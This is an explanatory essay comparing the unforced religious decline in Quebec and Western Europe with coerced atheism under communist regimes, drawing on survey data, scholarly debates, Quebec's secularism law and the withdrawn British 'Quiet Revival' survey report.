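# Voluntary Secularization in Quebec and Western Europe Compared with Coerced Atheism

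## What is being compared, and what would count as irreversible

Secularization is a decline in religious practice, in the importance of religion to people, or in religious affiliation. It was voluntary in Quebec and much of Western Europe, where it happened within a few decades without legal penalties for practising religion or a state campaign against it. Coerced atheism was the policy of communist governments in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which used penalties, exclusion and compulsory teaching to make people give up religion.

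Comparing the two records suggests that religious decline has partly reversed where states forced it, but not where it was unforced. Influence that people accept willingly may therefore last longer than change imposed on them. If so, the lesson would also apply outside religion, for instance to the news, music and conversation that AI systems select for willing users. But "forced", "decline" and "reversed" each have several meanings, and whether the claim is true can depend on which ones are used.

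### The two histories in brief

Before 1960 the Catholic Church oversaw most of Quebec's schooling and health care. *The Decline of the Catholic Religion*, on the history website La Révolution tranquille, cites the historian Lucia Ferretti's description of Catholicism as the principal organizer of Quebec society. English Canadians called Quebec the "priest-ridden province". In June 1960 voters elected a Liberal government under Jean Lesage, and the decade of reform that followed became known as the Quiet Revolution. The province took over schools and hospitals, set up a Ministry of Education in 1964, and hired lay staff for work that nuns had done. Religious practice fell steeply, although the province did not close churches or punish anyone for going to Mass, and schools nominally remained Catholic or Protestant.

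Soviet policy, by contrast, was coercive. Froese (2004), in *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia*, reports that the number of Russian Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 4,200 in 1941. The state executed religious leaders and included atheism in ordinary school lessons. Teachers sometimes told pupils to convert a family member as homework. For a time the government replaced the seven-day week with a six-day one so that believers could not rely on having Sunday off. After the Second World War, persecution mostly took the milder form of social sanctions.

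Communist rule lasted about seventy years in Russia and about forty in Eastern Europe, and its methods varied by country. When the restrictions eased, religious groups across the former Soviet Union grew quickly. *After Atheism* (Froese 2004) counts roughly 100 million people who joined one for the first time. These people had not left a religion themselves, so "return" describes the country better than it describes them.

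### Practice, importance and affiliation

Surveys usually measure religion by asking how often people attend services (practice), whether religion is important in their lives (importance), and whether they belong to a religion (affiliation). Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* (2025) summarizes a study of 111 countries and territories which found that the three tend to fall in that order from one generation to the next. The proposed explanation is that people give up attendance first because it takes time every week, whereas calling oneself a Catholic or a Muslim requires almost nothing.

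Secularization seems to have only begun in Senegal, where 78% of older adults attend services weekly. The share is 14 points lower among younger adults, but nearly everyone of any age identifies as Muslim and calls religion very important. Denmark is near the end of the process. Attendance and the importance people give religion are low at all ages there, and the remaining age gap is in affiliation. Among older adults, 79% belong to a religion, and the share is 26 points lower among adults under 40.

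Recovery here means a sustained rise in one of these measures after a fall, and it too depends on how much effort the measure requires of people. If affiliation is the easiest to keep, it should also be the easiest to regain. When a government falls and people connect their nationality with the old church, most of them can come to tell interviewers within a few years that they are Orthodox, without attending church on Sundays. Pew Research Center lists Russia, Georgia, Moldova and Azerbaijan among the exceptions to the usual sequence and describes nationalist religious revivals there since the Soviet collapse. Whether religion has recovered in such a country depends on which measure is used.

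Belief can also outlast all three. Survey respondents' later recollections of their childhoods suggest that only about 4% of Russian parents attended church by 1970. *Dreams of Secularization* (Froese 2008) nonetheless concludes that the destruction of religious institutions and the decline of practice never produced widespread disbelief. If that is right, part of the later rise in affiliation came from people who could finally express beliefs they had held all along, so that part did not reverse a loss of belief.

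### Who changed: an example with two towns

Two different processes can produce the same decline in church attendance in a survey. Two hypothetical towns each have 500 older adults and 500 younger ones. In each town, 400 of the older adults and 200 of the younger ones attend church every week, for a total of 600.

In the first town, nobody changes their habits. Over thirty years the older generation dies, the younger generation takes its place and keeps its 200 churchgoers, and a new generation grows up with only 100. The total falls from 600 to 300. This is called cohort replacement, in which a population changes because older people die and different younger people take their place.

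In the second town, the government starts dismissing churchgoers from their jobs. Within a year, half of the churchgoers at every age stop attending, which leaves 200 older and 100 younger churchgoers, again 300 in total. This is a period effect, a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time.

A survey taken after attendance fell would find the same figures in both towns, 40% among the old and 20% among the young, but their prospects for recovery are very different. The second town has 300 lapsed churchgoers who still know the hymns, and if the dismissals stop, some of them could be back the next Sunday. The first town has none, so to reach 600 again it would have to recruit 300 people who never had the habit.

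This difference shrinks over time. If the dismissals go on for thirty years and parents keep their children away from church to protect them, the second town comes to resemble the first as the lapsed churchgoers die. Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020), in *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*, argue that roughly this happened in East Germany, where state pressure drove people of every age out of the churches, and the period effect then became a cohort effect because the next generation grew up without religion. So it matters how long coercion lasts and how much parents keep passing on belief and practice to their children in private (religious transmission).

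Births can also work against secularization, and in principle they could make a country more religious without any adult changing their mind. A large share of younger Israelis were born to Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox parents, and Pew Research Center finds younger Israelis about as religious overall as their elders.

The processes are harder to tell apart in real data, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, and no statistical method can fully separate three quantities when any two determine the third. Voas and Chaves (2015), in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?*, therefore rely on graphs and judgment, drawing a line for each birth cohort as it ages. In Britain the lines for affiliation are nearly flat, with later cohorts generally below earlier ones. Flat lines could also appear if people became more religious with age while changes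 in society made them less so by exactly the same amount. Voas and Chaves find that far-fetched, because the two effects would have to balance for three decades in several countries at once. Cohort replacement is a much simpler explanation, though they have shown only that it is plausible.

Quebec seems to fit this slow process only partly. Mass attendance fell too quickly for the deaths of older generations to explain the whole decline, so many people who used to go must have stopped. They were lapsed churchgoers like those in the second town, and no law kept them from coming back.

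### From forced to free

"Voluntary" and "coerced" are the ends of a scale, and most of the interesting cases fall between them. At the coerced end are legal penalties. The Soviet state could execute believers or sentence them to decades of hard labour. Career penalties are less severe. East Germany obstructed the careers of Christians and the education of their children, and it offered the Jugendweihe, a secular coming-of-age ceremony, as a substitute for church confirmation. The ceremony was voluntary in theory, but it had limited success until 1958, when the state began to press families to take part. Young people who declined faced public ridicule and often could not go on to higher education, as Stolz and colleagues describe.

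Schooling is hard to place on the scale because it covers such different things. Soviet schools taught atheism outright. Even Quebec, the model case of voluntary secularization, involved some compulsion. In 1961 it passed a law raising the school-leaving age from 14 to 15, which compelled teenagers to attend school but did not penalize religion, and the cohorts it affected turned out less religious. Stolz (2020), in *Secularization theories in the twenty-first century*, reports Daniel Hungerman's estimate that one more year of schooling raised the share of people with no religion by about five percentage points.

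Social pressure from relatives and neighbours is closer to the free end, and plain preference is closer still. Stolz mentions a mother who would have liked her children to attend confirmation class but let them go dancing or swimming because they preferred it.

Pressure also worked in religion's favour. Stolz notes that states can encourage religion by prescribing it or by granting social benefits to those who conform. In tsarist Russia the Orthodox Church was almost an arm of the government. In Quebec parishes of the 1950s, where the Church's influence extended to schools and hospitals, staying away from Mass presumably had consequences, although it is hard to say how serious they were. Voas and Chaves describe a change in the United States from a culture in which quite unreligious people kept a religious identity to one in which they gave it up.

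The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating in public what one privately wants or believes, because of pressure. Froese applies it to believers who hid their faith under communism. It applies equally well to unbelievers in a Catholic village, which complicates the contrast between Quebec and Russia. To the extent that pressure filled Quebec's churches, their emptying after 1960 was the same kind of event as the Russian revival after 1991. In both cases, people stopped doing what they had never wanted to do. Practice would then have failed to return in Quebec simply because nobody has restored the pressure.

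### Three meanings of "irreversible"

The American magazine The Christian Century calls a decline of Quebec's sort "sudden and irrevocable" in *How Quebec went from one of the most religious societies to one of the least*. Taken literally, this means that reversal is impossible. A weaker claim is that reversal is possible but would be much harder than the original change. The weakest is that no reversal has happened so far.

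A long enough run of surveys can show whether religious decline has reversed, but it is harder to test the claim that reversing it would be difficult. LSE's *Religion is in decline in the West and America is no exception* (2016) comes close to making this claim when it describes generational decline as "very difficult to reverse", even though short-lived revivals can counteract it for a while. Stolz offers a reason. Religion, like a language, works only when other people use it too, and once a society has secular alternatives, it is hard to get nearly everyone to return to religion. This is a good argument for expecting reversal to be difficult. To observe how difficult it is, though, we need cases where people put real effort into reversing a decline, because declines that nobody has seriously tried to reverse reveal little about it.

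Decades of data can provide evidence about these two claims, but they cannot prove that reversal is impossible. In the sociologist David Voas's model of a secular transition, countries go through a similar decline of religion starting at different dates, and the whole process takes about two centuries. Quebec's record since 1960 covers about a third of that. Even a longer record would not be proof, because that would require a theory that rules out every way the decline could reverse, and the leading researchers do not claim to have one. Stolz thinks states can sometimes reverse secularization temporarily.

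A further problem with comparing the two records, perhaps the most serious, is that researchers can test for hysteresis in only one of them. A system shows hysteresis if it fails to return to its old state when the cause that moved it is removed. In the communist countries, the governments that punished religion fell, and researchers could watch what happened next. In Quebec and Western Europe, the suspected causes, such as longer schooling, greater material security and secular rivals to what churches offer, are all still present. Lasting decline in Quebec is therefore compatible with both hysteresis and its absence.

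### Four cells

Each decline can be placed in one of four categories, based on whether it was mainly chosen or mainly forced and whether it lasted or reversed. The placements below are provisional.

| | Decline has lasted | Decline has reversed, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly chosen** | Quebec, much of Western Europe | No clear case; claimed revivals in Western Europe are candidates |
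| **Mainly forced** | East Germany | Russia and several other post-communist countries |

The claim about willing adoption gets its appeal from two cells of the table: chosen declines that lasted (top left) and forced declines that reversed (bottom right). Looking only at those two would mislead even if the choice between freedom and force made no difference. If religion declined by choice in ten countries and by force in ten others, and eight declines in each group lasted, those two cells would hold eight chosen declines and two forced ones, and all ten would fit the claim. Testing the claim requires all four cells, because the share of chosen declines that lasted must be compared with the share of forced declines that lasted. East Germany, where a forced decline lasted, therefore counts against the claim, even though Russia fits it well.

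Some countries are hard to place in the table. Stolz and colleagues name Poland, Croatia, Bulgaria and Romania as countries where communist governments tried to secularize the population but succeeded much less than in East Germany. If force caused little decline in a country, there was little to reverse, and counting that country as a recovery would make imposed change look more fragile than it was. A country can also belong in one cell for affiliation and another for practice. The entries are not independent either. The Soviet republics lived under one regime that ended for all of them in the same year, so fifteen revivals there would be much weaker evidence than fifteen revivals in unconnected countries.

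## Quebec's loss of religious practice since 1960

The table lists Quebec's religious decline as chosen and lasting, based on attendance figures that contradict each other. Calling the decline chosen also needs some care, because the Church had run so much of daily life in the province.

### What the Church ran, and how the province took it over

In 1951 Quebec had one priest, friar or nun for every 90 Catholics, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Many worked in schools, hospitals and charities, so Catholic families dealt with the Church when a child started school, someone fell ill or money ran out, whether or not they attended Mass. The Church also represented the French Canadian nation. In 1905 the historian and politician Thomas Chapais called a non-Catholic French Canadian "an anomaly" and one who had left the faith "a monstrosity".

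While the province was taking over schools, hospitals and welfare, other organizations secularized themselves. La Révolution tranquille records that the Catholic workers' confederation became the Confédération des syndicats nationaux, the Catholic teachers' corporation took a secular name, and the Catholic farmers' union followed in the 1970s.

Religion left the schools much more slowly than the clergy did. Tremblay (2018), in *Catholicisme et éducation au Québec*, traces the process from the Parent commission, the 1960s inquiry that debated whether public schools should keep a religious status, and finds that an old attachment to Catholicism persisted through each reform. Laniel (2022), in *La thanatologie du catholicisme québécois*, notes that public schools remained Catholic until 2000. Pupils received religious instruction in their own faith, with the support of most parents, until 2008,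 when it was replaced by Ethics and Religious Culture, a course that taught about religions without teaching any of them as true. By then only about one Catholic in eight attended Mass weekly, so most of the decline happened while the schools were still teaching the catechism.

### The attendance figures and why they conflict

The highest figure for weekly attendance among Catholics in the years before the Quiet Revolution is 88%, for 1957. It appears in Faith Today's *Secularization in la Belle Province* (2017), which takes it from a 1993 book by the sociologist Reginald Bibby. *La langue gardienne de la religion / La religion gardienne de la langue ?* (Meunier, Wilkins-Laflamme and Grenier, 2013) gives 80% for 1965. *La religion à la carte au Québec* (Bibby and Archambault, 2008) gives a similar level for the mid-1960s, citing work by the sociologist Hans Mol.

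The bishops themselves gave a much lower estimate in a report to the Pope, putting regular attendance at 60% in 1960 and 25% by the time they wrote, according to Christianity Today's *Quebec's Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (1984). Figures from two dioceses support this estimate. Laniel quotes a standard history of Quebec in which weekly practice fell from 61% in 1961 to 30% in 1971 in the diocese of Montreal, and from 65% to 27% in the diocese of Saint-Jean.

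The figures most likely differ because the high ones record what Catholics said about themselves and the low ones record how many attended. Meunier and colleagues describe their 80% as people who said they went to Sunday Mass. The diocesan and episcopal figures probably come from counts taken at Mass, although neither Laniel nor Christianity Today gives the method. Because society expected everyone to attend, people who had missed a few Sundays had a reason not to tell an interviewer. If this explanation is right, 60% is the better estimate of attendance around 1960, and the gap of twenty or more points roughly indicates how strong the expectation was.

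The sources conflict again on the 1970s. Laniel reports weekly practice of 54.4% in 1974, while Bibby and Archambault report that 42% attended at least monthly in 1975. The monthly figure should be higher, since it includes everyone who attends weekly. The 54.4% appears to refer to Catholics and the 42% to all residents, which would explain part of the gap, but Bibby's figure for Catholics alone was 51%, still below Laniel's weekly figure. Bibby's Quebec samples were small (378 people in 2005, with a margin of error of about six points), and the two sources may have worded the question differently. Bibby and Archambault also quote the researcher Paul-André Turcotte's observation that "regular practice" meant every Sunday in the 1960s and later came to mean two to four Sundays a month.

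The most recent figure for weekly attendance among Quebec Catholics is also the lowest, at 2%, compared with 14% for Catholics in Canada as a whole (Catholic Register, 2023). It comes from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. Those years include the pandemic, when churches closed for long stretches, and a drop from 12% to 2% in about a decade would be faster than any since the 1970s. It is safer to treat the figure as confirmation that weekly practice is very low than to read it as a continuation of the earlier trend.

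The table keeps the different measures apart. Comparisons down a column are reasonable, and comparisons across columns mostly are not.

| Year | Catholics at weekly Mass | Bishops' and diocesan figures for Catholics | All residents attending at least monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 88% | | |
| 1960 | | 60% | |
| 1961 | | 61% (Montreal only) | |
| 1965 | 80% | | |
| 1971 | | 30% (Montreal only) | |
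| 1974 | 54.4% | | |
| 1975 | | | 42% |
| 1984 | | 25% | |
| 1985 | | | 39% |
| 1990 | 25.7% | | |
| 1995 | | | 32% |
| 1998 | 18.4% | | |
| 2005 | | | 22% |
| 2006 | 12.9% | | |
| 2010 | 12.4% | | |
| 2017–2022 | 2% | | |

Religious practice in Quebec fell for at least four decades, and no measure of it recovered at any point. Montreal lost half its church attendance in ten years, while the rest of the province lagged behind. Many Quebecers remember a faster decline, like the priest in Denys Arcand's film *Les invasions barbares* (2003) who recalls that the churches emptied within a few months in 1966.

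### Who stopped going

The Montreal figures alone show that churchgoers quit. If newcomers, whether young people or migrants, had made up a quarter of the diocese's Catholics by 1971 and never gone to Mass, while everyone else kept their habits, attendance would have fallen from 61% to about 46%. It fell to 30%, so many people who attended in 1961 must have stopped. This was a period effect, and it occurred without any threat to churchgoers' jobs.

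Bibby's surveys track the later decline among Quebec Catholics by generation. Among those born before 1946, 59% attended at least monthly in 1975, 58% in 1990 and 53% in 2005, so most who were still attending in the mid-1970s kept doing so. Among baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1965, attendance fell from 31% to 23% to 12% over the same years. Among those born later, it was 23% in 1990 and 16% in 2005. Attendance therefore declined after 1975 both because less observant generations replaced older ones and because boomers who had still been attending as young adults gradually stopped.

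Catholic boomers in Quebec kept leaving the church, while some in the rest of Canada may have returned once they had children. Outside Quebec, monthly attendance among Catholic boomers dipped from 47% to 40% but was back at 47% by 2005. The subgroups are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 35-point gap between Catholic boomers in Quebec and those in the rest of Canada is far too large to be noise. Bibby and Archambault expected monthly attendance among Quebec Catholics to fall to around 15% by 2025 as the oldest generation died.

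### Affiliation and baptism held for forty years, then gave way

Nearly all of the people who stopped attending church still called themselves Catholic. Catholics fell from 88% of Quebec's population in the 1961 census to 83% in 2001, while people with no religion rose from under 1% to 6%. Age made little difference. Meunier and colleagues find that 90.6% of Quebecers who spoke French at home in 2001 were Catholic, as were 83.4% of those aged 15 to 24.

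Parents also went on having their children baptized. The Church baptized about 87% of newborns in 1968 and 74.8% in 2001. Catholic weddings declined much more, as attendance did, from 90.6% of all weddings in 1968 to 31.6% in 2007, by which time about a third of Quebec couples lived together unmarried. Meunier and colleagues suggest that Quebecers withdrew from the parts of Catholicism that felt like institutional constraint, such as the Sunday obligation and the rules on sex and marriage, and kept the parts that tied them to family and nation. Baptism probably also lasted because it takes only one morning and grandparents care about it.

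This arrangement broke down soon after 2000. By 2008 the share of newborns baptized had fallen to 55.6%, and more than three quarters of the decline since 1968 had come in the last eight years. In 2010, 70.7% of Generation X and 59.4% of Generation Y called themselves Catholic. Immigration from non-Catholic countries explains only some of this. Among members of Generation Y who were born in Canada and grew up speaking French, only 65.2% called themselves Catholic. Meunier and colleagues found that baptisms fell just as steeply relative to births to French-speaking mothers or births to two Canadian-born parents. Laniel cites more recent survey data from a 2021 Statistics Canada report, in which 62% of the population was Catholic and about 20% had no religion, or 30% among the young.

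The young parents who stopped baptizing their children had mostly gone to Catholic public schools. But fewer of them had a parent who went to Mass, because their parents were mostly boomers. If that is why they stopped, religious instruction at school could not make up for the missing example at home, and affiliation outlasted practice by about one generation.

Bibby and Archambault had interpreted the same persistence more hopefully. In 2005, 63% of Quebec Catholics who attended less than monthly answered "yes" or "perhaps" when asked whether they would become more involved if they were certain it would benefit them or their families. Almost none wanted to switch to another religion. Bibby and Archambault concluded that demand for religion remained and that the Church was failing to meet it. But respondents were asked to assume a benefit that they doubted, and answering "perhaps" committed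 them to nothing. Within five years, affiliation among the young was falling fast.

### Rival explanations

The most familiar explanation, that the state replaced the Church, does not fit the timing well. On this account, people needed the clergy less and met them less once lay teachers and public hospitals took over their work. But attendance in Montreal was dropping steeply while most of the new institutions were still being built, and the schools kept their religious status throughout.

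Tremblay-Auger (2024), in *Institutions and Rapid Religious Reversals*, offers a version of the argument that better explains how quickly religious practice fell. In Quebec, the Catholic Church and the provincial state were intertwined and sustained each other. Religious schools and hospitals made people more religious, and religious people supported policies that kept those institutions religious. He calls this feedback a "political multiplier", and it can also amplify a decline in religion. In his account, low federal transfers and insufficient recruitment weakened the Church's welfare system in the 1950s. This allowed a different stable arrangement to emerge in the 1960s, in which a generous secular welfare state and a secular population supported each other.

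A hypothetical example shows why close ties would make the change fast. Suppose a shock lowers a population's religiosity by 5 points, and each point lost leads institutions to change in ways that lower it by another 0.8 points. The successive losses of 5, 4, 3.2 and so on add up to 25 points. If the ties are loose and the institutional response is only 0.2, the total loss is a little over 6 points. A simple multiplier like this works equally well in both directions, so explaining why a society stays at the new level after the original shock has passed also requires two separate equilibria. Tremblay-Auger's theory does describe a shift between two equilibria.

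Tremblay-Auger's account has the great advantage of explaining why religion declined much less in the rest of Canada. The other provinces had television, rising incomes and the contraceptive pill at about the same time, and their Catholics belonged to the same worldwide Church. Anything common to the whole country cannot by itself explain why Quebec went from the most religious province to the least religious in under two decades. Tremblay-Auger supports the theory with a dataset built from 80 historical polls. By Laniel's figures, however, Quebec had 7,908 priests and 45,253 members of religious orders in 1961, roughly the same ratio to Catholics as in 1951. If recruitment was insufficient, it must have been because demand for teachers and nurses grew faster than the population. The theory is also built around one fast reversal, so it needs to be tested on other cases. Tremblay-Auger suggests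 that it might apply to the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland.

Another explanation, from Pinto, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, is that committed Catholic laypeople and former Church professionals carried out much of the secularization because Catholic social teaching had come to welcome state intervention. The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965), the assembly of bishops that modernized Catholic doctrine, abandoned the idea that the state should be built around religion. It also put sincere faith and engagement in the world ahead of dutiful observance. These changes in Catholic thinking explain much of why the Church gave up its schools and hospitals with little resistance. They explain less of the decline in church attendance, since Catholics in Ontario heard the same message and kept attending at higher rates.

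Nationalism also changed. In Chapais's time the Church held French Canadians together, but from the 1960s a provincial government with its own schools, hospitals and economic policy could do so. Going to Mass was no longer part of being a loyal member of the nation. This change fits the differences between Quebec and the other provinces. It is also consistent with affiliation staying high while practice fell. According to Laniel, affiliation among French speakers fell only from 96.6% in 1971 to 86.7% in 2006, whereas it should have fallen early if the new nationalism had turned people against Catholicism itself. The new nationalism seems to have made practice unnecessary, while calling oneself Catholic remained useful as a mark of belonging.

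The last possible explanation is a change in women's lives and in sexual morality. The Canadian Encyclopedia attributes secularization partly to a "moral revolution", and the Church forbade the contraceptives that couples were starting to use. The collapse of Catholic marriage also supports this explanation. The survey evidence is harder to interpret. In 2005, 94% of Quebec Catholics who seldom attended Mass approved of artificial contraception within marriage, but so did 84% of those who attended at least monthly. Evidently, by then people could disagree with the Church about contraception and still go to Mass. That may not have been true in 1968, when priests asked about contraception in confession and a woman who wanted to limit her family had to choose between the pill and the sacraments. Surveys taken forty years later cannot show whether this conflict drove people away, because they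 count anyone who left over it among those who seldom attend.

These accounts are largely compatible. The ties between Church and state and the role of religion in national identity best explain why religious practice fell so much more steeply in Quebec than in its neighbours. The Council and the change in sexual morality reached Catholics everywhere, and may have triggered a decline that Quebec's institutions amplified.

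### How free the choice was

Compared with Soviet policy, the decline was clearly voluntary, and the state even paid for children's religious instruction until 2008. People chose freely whether to go to church, but they could influence whether nuns or civil servants ran the local hospital only collectively, by electing the governments that decided it. If Tremblay-Auger is right, those governments' decisions changed how religious people became.

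How freely people attended church before 1960 also matters. According to Laniel, the historian Gérard Bouchard, the writer Mathieu Bélisle and others have argued that French Canadians were never really believers. In their view, Catholicism consisted of institutions, rites and norms, so it could disappear without a counter-revolution. Laniel objects that nobody can know what the dead truly believed, and that a test of faith modelled on mystics and saints would disqualify ordinary believers almost anywhere.

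Data from after 1960 help somewhat here, because the pressure to profess belief had weakened by then. In a survey of 1,263 Catholic high school students that accompanied the bishops' 1984 report, 18% attended church regularly and 92% believed in God. In 2005, 89% of Quebec Catholics who attended less than monthly still believed. Belief fell later. In a 2021 poll that Laniel discusses, only 51% of Quebecers said they believed in God. These numbers are consistent with a population that believed in God but had been going to Mass more often than it wanted to, and hard to reconcile with one of secret unbelievers who dropped the pretence in the 1960s. So any preference falsification in Catholic Quebec mostly concerned practice, and its end may explain much of the early fall in attendance.

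### The secularism laws came afterwards

Quebec now has a law that restricts religious expression. Bill 21, passed in June 2019, bars public school teachers, police officers, judges and other officials in positions of authority from wearing religious symbols at work, and requires people who give or receive public services to uncover their faces. The ban covers crosses as well as headscarves, turbans and skullcaps (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols*, 2026). Opponents say it discriminates especially against Muslim women.

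The province protected the law in advance with the notwithstanding clause of Canada's constitution, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time. A Quebec court upheld most of the law in 2021 but exempted English-language school boards. The Court of Appeal removed that exemption in 2024, according to CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court rules secularism law is constitutional, English schools rebuffed*. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026). All seven judges struck down one provision, which required members of the provincial legislature to sit with their faces uncovered.

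The court was more divided than that outcome suggests. Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that three of the seven judges would have struck down the law for violating the constitution's guarantee of equal rights for men and women. Four held that courts may declare that a law violates rights even while the override protects it, but a different majority of four declined to do so in this case. The symbols ban therefore stands. The province renewed the override in 2024 and must decide in 2029 whether to renew it again.

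François Legault, the premier whose government passed the law, described secularism as a collective choice "in continuity with the Quiet Revolution". The law cannot have caused the decline in religious practice, because weekly attendance among Catholics was already down to 12.4% nine years before it passed, and baptisms had been falling fast since about 2000. If there is a causal link, it is more likely that the population's departure from the Church made the legislature willing to restrict religious dress.

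The law affects how to read Quebec's figures from now on. If a Muslim teacher takes off her headscarf to keep her job and later reports that religion matters less to her, that change would not count as voluntary secularization in the sense used here, because she was responding to a career penalty. Such cases may become more common, since the Parti Québécois, which won the provincial election a few weeks before the ruling, has promised to broaden the restrictions on religion in public institutions, as The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports.

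## Western Europe's decline and the claims of a revival

Religious practice also fell across Western Europe without legal penalties, but the timing varied greatly between countries. The figures below come from church counts, censuses and surveys, so they are more reliable for tracking change within each country than for comparing how religious the countries were.

| Country | Practice | Affiliation |
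|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Catholics at weekly Mass: about 64% in 1966, about a quarter by the late 1970s | Any religion: 82% in 1960, a little over 40% in the early 2020s |
| Ireland | Catholics at weekly Mass: 91% in 1973–74, about a third by the mid-2010s | Catholic: 95% in 1961, 92% in 1991, 69% in 2022 |
| West Germany | Catholics at Sunday Mass: 50% in 1950, 46% in 1960, 37% in 1970, 22% in 1990 (all Germany: under 7% in 2024) | Protestant or Catholic church members: 94% in 1970, about 85% in 1987 (all Germany: under half since 2022) |
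| Britain | Sunday attendance in England: 12% in 1979, 6% in 2005. Weekly Christian attendance in Britain: 8% in 2018, 5% in 2025 | Any religion: about 69% in 1983, 49% in 2025 |

The Netherlands resembled Quebec most closely. Dutch Catholics had their own schools, unions, newspapers and broadcaster, and their Mass attendance collapsed about as fast as Montreal's. This happened even though the state kept paying for religious schools, and most Dutch primary schools are still nominally Catholic or Protestant. The decline began earlier and was slower among Dutch Protestants. By the 1930 census, 14% of the population already had no religion.

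Religious practice in Ireland also collapsed quickly, but a generation later. More than 80% of Catholics there still attended Mass weekly around 1990. In the following years the public learned that bishops had concealed child abuse by priests, and these revelations probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

Attendance among West German Catholics fell more gradually, by seven to nine points in each decade between 1960 and 1990. Affiliation remained high for a long time, even though church members pay a surcharge of 8% or 9% on their income tax. Millions of people who seldom attended paid this surcharge for decades. To leave, members must make a formal declaration to the authorities.

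Britain's decline started earliest and was the slowest. In all four countries, affiliation fell after practice did, as the secular transition model predicts. Pew Research Center places many European countries in the late stage of that transition.

### Whether the 1960s were a rupture

Historians disagree about how sudden the British decline was. Callum Brown argued in *The Death of Christian Britain* (2001) that Britain remained a Christian society until about 1963 and then secularized abruptly. His evidence included a fall of about two fifths in Church of England confirmations during the 1960s, as well as magazines, autobiographies and interviews in which women had long described a good life in Christian terms. In his account, women stopped doing so when they encountered other ideas of what a woman could be in the 1960s, and because mothers had done the most to keep families in church, their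 children stopped going too.

The sociologist Steve Bruce regards the 1960s as part of a much longer decline, driven by religious diversity, individualism and other features of industrial society. In *When was secularization?* (2010), he and Tony Glendinning pointed to the Second World War, which disrupted family and parish life, as an earlier turning point. In *The Religious Crisis of the 1960s* (2007), Hugh McLeod gives weight to long-term causes but also describes a crisis across the Western world between about 1958 and 1974, which he compares in importance to the Reformation.

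Brown and Bruce measure partly different things. Brown asks whether people used Christianity to describe themselves and judge their conduct, while Bruce mostly counts members and attenders. Attendance could have fallen slowly even if people's ideas of what a respectable life required changed suddenly.

Ireland had television and the Second Vatican Council at the same time as other countries, yet nearly all of its Catholics still attended Mass in 1974. The 1960s alone therefore cannot have been enough to cause a rupture. Brown's argument about changes in women's lives fits Ireland better than his dating of the decline to the 1960s, since Ireland banned the sale of contraceptives until 1979 and women's lives changed later there.

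The dispute also bears on whether the decline could be reversed, because only a sudden rupture leaves many lapsed churchgoers who could return. As in Quebec, most Dutch Catholics who had stopped attending by 1980 had grown up going to Mass. Few of them returned. It is harder to say how many adults stopped attending in Britain. Voas and Chaves found that affiliation there changed little within each cohort, but their cohort lines begin in the 1980s, too late to show what adults did in 1963.

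### The Quiet Revival survey

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which claimed that religious decline in Britain had reversed. The report relied on YouGov surveys of adults in England and Wales from 2018 and 2024, the second with about 13,000 respondents. The share attending church at least monthly rose from 8% to 12%, or by more than two million people. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it rose from 4% to 16%, and among young men from 4% to 21%, according to Christian Today's *Signs of 'quiet revival' in the UK should encourage the Church*. If the rise had been real and had lasted, it would have been the first clear case of voluntary secularization reversing.

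The churches' own counts did not match the claimed revival. In the magazine Premier Christianity, Fowle recounts the journalist Tim Wyatt's objection that the latest Church of England figures had risen by only 1.6%, so millions of new worshippers would have had to join smaller churches that publish no comparable statistics. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* reported that random-sample surveys showed no clear evidence of a revival. The political scientist John Curtice had reached the same conclusion in December, and Pew found that his paper received no media coverage in its first three weeks, while the press kept citing the original report.

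YouGov told the Bible Society in mid-February that it had concerns about the data, and in early March that its anti-fraud systems had failed. The society withdrew the report on 26 March 2026. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026) prints both organizations' statements. YouGov took full responsibility and said that the fraudulent respondents belonged to the demographic groups the survey had particularly emphasized. There were enough of them to make "a few points difference to the key result". Since the key result had risen by only four points, fraud could account for most or all of the increase. The sociologist David Voas criticized the Bible Society, saying it had ignored months of warnings from experts about exactly this problem.

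### Why volunteers can produce a revival

YouGov's survey used an opt-in panel, whose members sign up themselves, often through advertisements, and earn rewards for answering. Some rush through the questions to get the reward. Others live abroad or answer several times under different names. Pew adds that the political scientist Sean Westwood has shown how easily people can program large language models to take such surveys under several invented identities.

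False answers do harm mainly when they are concentrated in particular age groups. In Premier Christianity, Pew's Conrad Hackett says that bogus respondents are often a large share of those who claim to be young adults, and that they tend to answer "yes" regardless of the question. In one Pew test on an opt-in sample, 12% of the supposed young adults said they had a licence to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over.

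A made-up example shows how few bogus respondents are needed to inflate a survey's attendance rate. Suppose 1,000 respondents say they are under 25, but only 800 are genuine, and 5% of those attend church monthly. If half of the 200 bogus respondents also claim monthly attendance, they add 100 churchgoers to the 40 genuine ones, and the measured rate is 14%. A larger sample, even one of 13,000 people, reduces random error but not this bias. Weighting does not correct it either, because a weighting formula treats a man pretending to be 22 as a 22-year-old.

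The Bible Society maintains that a revival is under way and now relies on other evidence. Fowle lists a 134% rise in Bible sales between 2019 and 2025, 13% growth in average attendance at evangelical churches, and a survey by British Youth for Christ in which weekly attendance among 11- to 18-year-olds rose from 4% to 8%. Book sales do not measure attendance, and evangelical churches can grow by attracting people from other churches. The survey would be stronger evidence if it used a random sample, but Fowle does not report how the charity found its 1,000 respondents.

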